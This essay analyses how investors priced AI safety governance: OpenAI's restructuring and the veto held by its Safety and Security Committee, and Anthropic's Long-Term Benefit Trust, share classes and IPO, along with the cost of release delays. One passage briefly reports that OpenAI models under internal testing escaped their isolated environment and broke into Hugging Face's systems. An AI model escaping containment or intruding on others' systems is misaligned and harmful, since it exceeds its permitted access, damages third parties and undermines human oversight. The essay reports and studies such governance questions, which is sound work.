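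OpenAI's valuation before the new money was $260 billion, whether or not it restructured. If it failed to restructure, the investment would be smaller but at the same price, so we cannot calculate a percentage discount from the terms.

SoftBank also obtained some protection against losses. Once OpenAI restructured, SoftBank would hold preferred shares, which entitled it to be repaid before ordinary shareholders received anything. Suppose it had paid $30 billion for 10 percent of a $300 billion company that was later sold for $100 billion. Ordinary shares would return $10 billion, while preferred shares would return the full $30 billion if the sale raised enough to repay everyone with the same right. This protection reduces how much an investor could lose from a damaging veto, so the headline valuation could leave out part of the governance discount.

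### Did investors object to the cap or to the board?

OpenAI's plan went further than SoftBank's published condition. In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control and leave it with a minority stake, which could affect how the company managed AI risks (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity* (2024)). The plan OpenAI announced that December would have made the non-profit a shareholder that supported work in areas such as health care and education.

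OpenAI argued that investors disliked the non-profit's control itself. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter defending its plans to California's attorney general, OpenAI claimed that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of its non-profit governance, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

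OpenAI wrote the letter while asking a regulator for permission, and Altman was defending the company in court, so both had a reason to exaggerate. The claim could still be true, because the price that some investors paid would not reflect the views of those who refused to buy.

The economist Luigi Zingales also thought control was the real issue, though he opposed the restructuring. He argued that capping returns at 100 times the money invested hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise funds, so the restructuring must have been meant to overrule the non-profit's mandate. His argument is persuasive for the investors of 2019 but weaker for those of 2024, because OpenAI had said that later caps would be lower, and a company worth $157 billion has much less room to grow a hundredfold.

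In May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that it would keep the non-profit in control but remove the profit caps. SoftBank paid in full that December. Its co-investors contributed $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned, bringing the total to $41 billion (SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025)).

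This payment is weaker evidence than it looks. SoftBank had promised to pay if OpenAI changed its waterfall, and the published terms did not let it refuse on the grounds that the non-profit had kept control. It also bought at the price agreed in March, which valued OpenAI at about $300 billion including the new money, while the October restructuring valued it at about $500 billion. SoftBank would have gained by paying unless it thought OpenAI was worth at least 40 percent less than the October valuation. SoftBank's published condition is more informative, because it did not require the non-profit to give up control.

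### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI could not easily restructure over their objections. Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for many conditions. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares that had no cap on returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

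The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This gives it an extra financial reason to want OpenAI to grow.

Investors conceded more than they would have under the earlier plan. That plan would have given the non-profit a stake of about 10 to 20 percent, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. The non-profit ended up with a larger stake and kept control. Whitmer had campaigned against the original plan, but he still considered the final deal bad compared with what OpenAI should have been, because the public lost its claim to profits above the caps and the non-profit lost exclusive control of the most advanced AI.

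Only the foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. According to the podcast, holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove a director. Investors can therefore punish a director who defies them, but the foundation would choose the replacement.

The foundation can give up its special voting shares if its board chooses to. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights. The state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the change. Investors who wanted to remove the veto would have to persuade the foundation's directors and risk a dispute in a San Francisco court.

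OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval too, and the concessions Microsoft won were commercial. Its rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches the full range of human abilities. Those rights now run until 2032, and Microsoft can sell AGI products independently. None of these reported concessions limited the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

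### How the veto works

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of employees assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule that decision even if the model meets every threshold in the framework.

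The California agreement also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The value of this right depends on what happens if the committee does nothing. If a release needs the committee's consent, its four busy members can delay a model by asking for more time, but if they have to object, the model goes out unless they act quickly. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers including Whitmer, complains that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security".

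Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press that its job covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot that harms people's mental health, as Fortune reported. A broader remit exposes more of OpenAI's products to a veto, including consumer products that pose no threat of catastrophe.

Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's other three members also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. On safety questions they must consider only the mission, but on most other questions they have to weigh shareholders' returns. They could approve a budget that relies on a new model and then have to decide, as committee members, whether to block the model.

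Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as its second director who does not also sit on the company's board. Shared directors do benefit investors, and perhaps safety, because they learn about a model's problems early and can ask for changes before a delay becomes expensive.

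### Has the committee used its power?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in October 2025, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter supplied some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

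The committee became an independent oversight body in September 2024, according to The Decoder. If it made both formal requests in the 20 months before Kolter testified, it averaged 1.2 a year, compared with the 0.2 a year assumed in the first example of the valuation formula. If each delay costs 2 percent of the company's value, 1.2 delays a year would lower that value by 24 percent, before counting any accidents prevented. If each delay costs only 0.1 percent, the reduction would be 1.2 percent.

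Kolter's testimony does not settle how much the veto costs, because Not For Private Gain found no details of when or why the committee had intervened. Managers' lack of resistance would fit with delays of a week or two, which they have little reason to fight, though they might fight hard against a delay of six months.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI closely. As of September 2026, the group had found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, although the foundation had hired people to give away money. The group is a critic of the restructuring, but its concern is reasonable because part-time directors who depend on the company's staff for information may not know which questions to ask.

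OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026, models under internal testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees development, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about earlier warning signs.

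OpenAI's managers have sometimes held models back on their own. In August 2026 the company announced that it would slow the development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). In September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee's veto adds less to investors' costs the more often managers stop dangerous models themselves.

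### What investors paid

OpenAI's valuation rose throughout these changes:

| Date | Event | Approximate valuation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Share sale | $30 billion |
| February 2024 | Share sale after Altman's return | $80 billion |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | SoftBank's commitment of up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | Restructuring | $500 billion |
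| May 2026 | Valuation reported during the Musk trial | $852 billion |

The last figure comes from Fortune (2026). Some of the increase after October 2025 is simply the cash that new investors put in.

SoftBank's second large commitment is better evidence than its first because the attorneys general had already published the committee's powers and SoftBank was free to decline. On February 27, 2026, it agreed to invest a further $30 billion, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It paid the second of three $10 billion instalments in July (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

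A veto that made investors unwilling to buy would have prevented this deal, but one that merely lowered the price would not.

### Acceptance, or an expectation that nothing will happen?

A small governance discount alone cannot show whether investors consider the committee harmless or expect it to back down. If the committee halted a major model for six months, investors who had expected it to back down would want to pay much less.

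The 2024 round is weak evidence that investors accepted the SSC's authority. The non-profit's board had set out that authority on September 15, 17 days before the round closed, and none of the reported terms mentioned it. But OpenAI was also planning to end the non-profit's control within two years, so investors expected the committee to lose its independence and had no need to bargain over it.

By October 2025, investors could no longer bargain away the veto, because the attorneys general had made it a condition of the restructuring. Investors who wanted uncapped shares had to accept the veto too. They evidently preferred this to the old structure, but that shows only that they valued removing the caps more than whatever they expected the veto to cost them.

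Many investors probably expected the committee to be mild. They had watched the board reverse itself within days in 2023, and most of the committee's members also helped run the company. Whitmer questioned whether the members would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee was not entirely passive, but he testified in May 2026, after SoftBank had made its commitment in February. SoftBank's July payment only fulfilled that commitment. Large investors may have known about the delays privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

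At most, the record shows that investors will fund a company whose safety committee can cause delays that its managers tolerate. OpenAI's committee is not known to have stopped an important model for months against the managers' wishes, so there is no evidence of what investors would charge to fund a company whose committee did.

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted reports that OpenAI planned to list on a stock exchange in 2027 or sooner. Later that month, investors learned that it would not list in 2026. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's voting rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. SoftBank's preferred shares would convert to ordinary shares when OpenAI went public, so SoftBank would lose its right to be repaid first and share the full risk of a costly veto with the other shareholders. OpenAI would probably also have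 to describe the committee's approval right in its prospectus, which would give new investors a better idea of what they were accepting.

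## How did investors price Anthropic's governance when it went public?

Anthropic, an AI developer whose safety trust can elect most of its directors, listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Investors paid $83 a share, above the company's proposed range, although it had warned them in its prospectus that they would have almost no influence. The trust did not stop Anthropic from selling shares, but nobody knows how much more investors would have paid without it. The share price has since moved too much to reveal a modest governance discount.

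### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and public investors can buy only one of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes the structure as "novel". It separates votes from money almost completely:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
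|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
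| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Class F share gives the founders more durable control than ordinary dual-class shares. A founder with ten-vote shares loses a voting majority after falling below about 9 percent ownership of the company, but the Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote no matter how many other shares exist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98 percent of their other shares.

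The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold roughly 13 percent of the company's equity and at least 50.1 percent of the general vote. The gap between their share of the vote and their share of the equity is at least 37 percentage points, compared with an average of about 20 for insiders at American dual-class companies. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they do, their stake will fall below 3 percent and the gap will approach the 49 points at Novo Nordisk. They may still control some of the votes attached to the shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares owned by charities.

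Founder control has two limits. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

Amazon and Google have the most money at stake among outside investors, but their Class N shares carry no votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Two investors with 28 percent between them could threaten to vote against the directors at most companies, but Amazon and Google have to rely on their contracts as suppliers and lenders for influence.

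### Who elects the seven directors?

The trust votes on four of the seven board seats but can fill only three of them without anyone else's agreement, which is why some reports say it elects four directors and others say three.

According to the Associated Press, the trust nominates and elects the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove anyone, and the founders are likely to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic, in which one person or group has most of the votes.

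Suppose the trustees want to stop a model that the founders want to release. The three directors the trust was free to choose vote to stop it, and the three elected in the general shareholder vote, which the founders control, vote to release it. The seventh director decides. Whichever way he votes, the trustees cannot replace him without the committee's consent, and the founders cannot remove him because only the trust can vote him out. He is fairly independent of both sides once in office, but only someone acceptable to both will be appointed.

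In October 2026, shortly before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. The trust had held the right to elect a majority since February, but because of the empty seat, the directors it had chosen could not have outvoted the other three.

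Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. Trustees who disagree with the directors have to go through the effort of removing them, and they "may not be able to remove a majority". This is reassuring for an investor who fears that the trust will hold back products, but worrying for one who fears that the founders will answer to nobody.

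### Who can stop a release?

Anthropic's managers make the main decision about releasing a model, so their power to stop a release is not a launch veto. Before each release, an employee group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). They can delay the model, withhold it, or restrict access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

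The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the process. The full board can overrule or replace the chief executive, so a majority of directors could stop any release if they learned of the danger in time.

The trustees can directly veto a launch in only one situation. If Anthropic's case for proceeding with a dangerous model relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, the trustees have to work through the directors they elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

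The trustees' veto applies when a delay is likely to be expensive. The argument about other developers' models makes sense only if rivals have already released something similar, and a company that waits may then lose its customers for good. The veto may also protect the public less in that case, because the dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But every developer can use the same argument to justify releasing a dangerous model after somebody else has, so an outside body that can reject that argument has some value to the public even if each refusal costs shareholders money.

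The valuation formula gives a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose Anthropic makes five major releases a year, one in ten needs the trustees' approval, and they refuse one request in ten. They would block an average of one release every 20 years. If each refusal lets a rival take the lead and costs 10 percent of the company's value, the discount is 5 percent, or about $4 a share at the offer price, before counting the benefit of any accidents prevented.

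Investors may also doubt that the veto will last. It comes from a company policy that Anthropic had already revised in February 2026, when it changed its commitment to pause development. The power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt releases has a firmer legal basis, because OpenAI agreed to it with a state attorney general.

Sharma argues that a company should test its safety rules by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the second. If a delayed model kept revenue flat for one quarter instead of growing another 45 percent, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion in sales. That is 0.6 percent of its value at the offer price, provided growth then returned to its previous path. If customers switched to a rival during the delay, the loss could be many times larger.

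### Who can change the trust, or enforce it?

Shareholders may be able to take the trust's powers away. Its designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement, and that this power "safeguards the interests of stockholders" if the trustees behave badly. The majority required would grow as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful, so investors would have the most protection while the trust was untested.

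Anthropic kept the required shareholder majorities secret for years. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that nobody could judge this safeguard without knowing them, and that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might easily reach them. As late as October 22, 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later.

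The threat to the trust now seems to come from inside the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse their board's decision by threatening to resign. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat their trustees simply by voting. They would also have a financial reason to, because both groups own shares or hold rights to receive them. This gives outside investors some protection, since a trust that destroyed much of the company's value would make thousands of employees poorer, and they could help remove its powers. It also makes the trust less able to protect the public, because the trust would be most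 vulnerable when its decision was most expensive.

Outside shareholders would find it very hard to enforce the trust agreement in court. Sharma reports that, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends. The founders' Class F share and any shares owned by trustees do not count towards the total. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

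If Class A shares make up about two-thirds of the company, 10 percent of them would cost roughly $70 billion at the offer price. By contrast, a shareholder needs only $2 million of shares to sue a listed public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance its duties. An investor who bought at the listing also could not meet the one-year condition until November 2027. Public shareholders therefore depend on the trustees, the company or the founders to enforce an agreement meant to restrain the company.

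The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. According to Lichtenberg, four of the five seats were filled in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine heads a Washington think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security.
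- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety, which supports his view. The directors they had elected by October included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Investors probably find such people less alarming than safety researchers. But drug companies have long had to wait for outsiders to approve their products, so Narasimhan's background need not make him lenient.

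Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that PBC status alone would have been too weak, because it permits directors to consider the public but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. This agrees with the evidence from other PBCs, whose shareholders can drop the mission or replace the board. The trust strengthens PBC status because it elects three directors without anyone's consent. But it makes directors accountable to four or five people whom the public did not choose and cannot remove, so the public still has to rely on the trustees' judgment.

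### What did the prospectus tell investors?

Anthropic warned investors before they bought shares that they would have little power. It said Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." put to a shareholder vote. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI, and said its risk assessments might lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model.

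Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He said it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He added that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

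His reading matters for the price because investors discount shares for a governance power according to how often they expect somebody to use it. A buyer who believed Anthropic would never wait while its rivals advanced had no reason to pay less because of a possible delay. But companies have an incentive to sound normal when selling shares, so the prospectus may understate how cautious Anthropic's leaders would be in a crisis. If so, the buyers of November 2026 got a less commercial company than they paid for.

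### What did investors say about governance?

Most of the public comment came from journalists and analysts before the sale. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that Anthropic's benefit-corporation status "could cause some investors to discount the stock". The Associated Press said that shareholders generally do not prefer this structure, because it gives the board more power.

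Before the prospectus appeared, *Anthropic* (2026), from the data company PitchBook, scored Anthropic 8.0 for governance and estimated that the score could end up anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. That was the widest range for any item on the scorecard, and most of it lay below 8.0. PitchBook's analysts did not yet know whether the founders would get special voting shares or whether the trust would keep its status. The prospectus later confirmed both.

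When Anthropic's managers met potential public investors before the listing, they emphasised rapidly rising revenue and fast-improving technology, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz. Governance was not part of their sales pitch. This fits the view that governance was a minor concern for buyers, but managers choose what to emphasise, and investors who disliked the structure could offer a lower price without complaining.

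In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They evidently agreed, since the new structure took effect at the listing. Any discount would reduce the value of their shares, so their consent suggests that they expected a small one or thought they had no better option. The founders and their colleagues also owned shares, so the approval is weaker evidence than a vote by outsiders alone would be.

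### How the market priced the shares

Early estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion, before the company set a price range that implied $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A governance discount might account for part of the decline, since the prospectus came out during this period. But the prospectus also contained Anthropic's finances, debts and large spending plans, and investors were selling AI shares generally at the time, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*.

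Demand turned out to be stronger than the range suggested. Anthropic first planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, and in the end it offered 980 million at $83. The later prices come from the Associated Press, Zinner and Fortune:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| November 10 | Anthropic sets its price range | $70 to $78 |
| November 19 | Investors buy at the offer price | $83 |
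| November 19 | Close on the first day of trading | About $97 |
| November 20 | Close on the second day | $88.91 |
| Within a week of listing | Shares fall below the offer price | Under $83 |
| December 4 | Shares recover | About $120 |

The public offering was worth about $81 billion. A private sale added $26 billion, and the banks managing the offering used an option to buy extra shares, bringing the total to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to the existing shareholders who sold.

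EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that the private sale depended on the public offering going ahead. The seven buyers (Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) all received non-voting Class N shares. Their purchases are weak evidence that sophisticated investors did not mind the governance, because Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of the money under earlier agreements and most of the buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. A supplier may buy shares partly to help its customer keep ordering, so the price it accepts reveals little about how it values the trust.

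The 17 percent gain on the first day, like Lemonade's, shows only that the offer price was too low, so it is no better as a measure of how investors priced Anthropic's governance. If the company and its banks had sold all 980 million shares at the first day's closing price, they would have raised almost $14 billion more.

The fall below $83 also doesn't show that investors had second thoughts about governance, because they knew the terms of the trust before they bought and those terms did not change in the following days. The shares then rose by more than 45 percent, from below the offer price to about $120 by December 4, again without any known change in the trust's powers. Whatever caused it, the rise was many times larger than the $4 a share in the example of a veto once every 20 years.

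### Why the price cannot reveal a discount

It is hard to isolate what investors charge for a launch veto because there is no identical company without the trust to compare Anthropic with. The trust's designers called it "a kind of modest experiment". In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita likewise discussed the prospectus as an experiment in corporate governance.

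With each share, buyers accepted a safety trust, permanent votes for the founders, PBC status and a fund holding about 5 percent of the company for public benefit. These arrangements may affect the price in opposite directions. Some investors might pay more because the founders can restrain the trust, and others because the trust can restrain the founders. Even a perfect estimate of the total discount would not show how much of it came from the trustees' power over releases.

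The price gap between voting and non-voting shares also cannot show how investors priced Anthropic's governance. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so outsiders rarely trade non-voting shares. Even if they did, the founders' voting majority would probably keep the gap close to zero, as at Alphabet.

Anthropic's growth affects its value much more than any plausible discount does. Revenue that grows 45 percent a quarter more than quadruples in a year. At 43 percent a quarter, it ends the year about 5 percent lower than at 45 percent. Two investors whose forecasts of quarterly growth differ by two percentage points could therefore disagree about the company's value by as much as the entire discount in the earlier example.

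Before the shares traded, prediction markets gave a rough measure of how sensitive investors were to growth. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that the third-quarter results lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4 percent, even though many people already knew the company had had a difficult period. A similar estimate for October 26, when Anthropic published its trust agreement, would have been the closest thing to an event study of the trust. But it could not have isolated the trust's effect, because investors also learned about the founders' control and the company's finances that day.

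Anthropic's size is one reason to expect a small discount. Hardly anyone could afford to buy a company worth more than $1 trillion, so the trustees' influence over a sale should cost investors much less than it would at a company the size of Hershey. The remaining cost comes from delayed products, and nobody has measured it.

### A comparison with OpenAI

A company's value divided by its revenue, called its revenue multiple, allows a crude comparison between developers of different sizes. All else equal, a governance discount should lower this multiple.

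The calculation is uncertain even for Anthropic alone, because analysts count its shares differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found about 13.1 billion shares in the filing, plus almost 2.9 billion that employees and others could receive later through options and stock awards. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth $1.09 trillion without those later shares and $1.32 trillion with them. The widely reported figure of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share implies nearly 18 billion shares, or about $1.49 trillion at the offer price.

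OpenAI's most recent valuation in the public record of the Musk trial was $852 billion. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. Multiplying each company's third-quarter revenue by four gives these results:

| Company and method | Value | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing shares only | $1.09 trillion | $67 billion | 16 |
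| Anthropic, with options and stock awards | $1.32 trillion | $67 billion | 20 |
| Anthropic, widely reported share count | $1.49 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, revenue as reported | $852 billion | $40 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI, revenue adjusted to Anthropic's method | $852 billion | $56 billion | 15 |

The last row is needed because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Axios reported in October that adjusting for this difference raised an estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion, an increase of 40 percent.

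Anthropic's valuation per dollar of revenue ranged from about a quarter below OpenAI's to nearly half above it, depending on the method. Private valuations usually include options and stock awards, so 20 or 22 times revenue is the fairer figure for Anthropic. With the revenue adjustment, that would imply a premium over OpenAI. This premium shouldn't be credited to the trust, because Anthropic's revenue was growing faster and OpenAI's valuation was months older.

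Both figures could also include a discount. OpenAI has a safety committee with a more explicit power to halt releases than Anthropic's trustees have, so comparing the two companies cannot show what either would be worth without such a body. If each veto lowered its company's value by 5 percent, the comparison would not reveal the discount.

Developers without a safety body are even harder to compare with Anthropic. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX combines its AI division with rockets and satellites. Any difference between their multiples and Anthropic's would mainly reflect those other businesses.

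Now that Anthropic's shares trade, researchers can at least watch how the price reacts if the trustees refuse to approve a release, remove a director or lose their powers. Early trading suggests how large a reaction would have to be for researchers to detect it. If the shares typically move by 5 percent a day for unrelated reasons, only a move of about 10 percent or more would stand out clearly. At $120 a share, a 10 percent move would change the company's value by about $190 billion, including options and stock awards.

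## How does the need for capital shape safety bodies at AI companies?

AI companies need so much outside money that financing can weaken a safety body even if no investor asks for it. Anthropic could easily afford to hold back a model for 90 days, but it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars that it can pay only if it keeps growing. The evidence that capital erodes safety powers is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, though it blamed competition and politics, and Google refused to give its AI lab DeepMind legal independence. Yet OpenAI's safety committee kept its veto through a restructuring that investors had demanded, and Anthropic's trustees gained new powers two months after the company dropped its promise.

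### How money puts pressure on a veto

AI developers order computing power, or compute, long before they use it. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments that this total excludes. Developers still owe such payments if a safety body stops the model whose revenue was supposed to cover them.

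Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a 90-day halt, it would still owe $3.75 billion, and it would lose the capacity just as the halt ended and the model could launch. It would probably do better to keep the contract and use the chips for existing models or safety tests.

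Employees who own shares lose money when a late launch lowers the share price. If the price falls by 5 percent, someone with $4 million of shares loses $200,000. A safety committee relies mainly on these same employees to find and report a model's flaws, which they have a financial reason to play down. But researchers who joined a company because of its safety record may leave if it releases something dangerous.

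Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Their shares carry no general vote, but Zinner writes that the suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The chipmaker AMD, for example, will provide up to $2.5 billion more as deliveries and use of its chips reach agreed milestones. A long halt could reduce Anthropic's need for new chips and delay that money. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not mean suppliers have used them to pressure the company.

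A supplier may benefit from a halt. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic but also sells competing AI models. If a halt cut Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Google would lose $1.34 billion on its shares. It would still gain overall if its own models attracted customers worth more than that.

Delaying a launch costs a company more when it has rivals, because it has to sell an older model against their newer ones. Competition already affects Anthropic's prices. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

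The pressure is greatest at a company that will soon need to raise money again. Suppose a start-up has $3 billion and spends $500 million a month more than it earns. It plans to launch a model in one month and then look for investors, with five months of cash left. If its safety committee delays the launch by three months, the start-up will begin negotiating with only two months of cash. Investors, who have just seen that the committee is willing to act, could then demand a weaker one.

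### Could Anthropic afford a 90-day halt?

Sharma's test of a 90-day delay covers a company's bills and cash as well as its lost sales. Anthropic has published enough figures for a rough version of the test.

Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. It also has to pay $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments in the year after September 30, or about $17.7 billion a quarter if the payments are evenly spread. Together these come to $35.2 billion a quarter. That total overstates spending because it counts some compute twice and includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges, but a margin is sensible because expenses had risen by about two-thirds in a single quarter.

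Revenue was $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in early reports and about 47 percent above the second quarter. The table compares another quarter of equally fast growth with three possible outcomes of a halt:

| Revenue during the 90 days | Amount | Cash shortfall | Extra shortfall caused by the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by another 47 percent (no halt) | $24.9 billion | $10.3 billion | n/a |
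| Stays the same | $17.0 billion | $18.2 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Falls by a quarter | $12.7 billion | $22.5 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Falls to zero | $0 | $35.2 billion | $24.9 billion |

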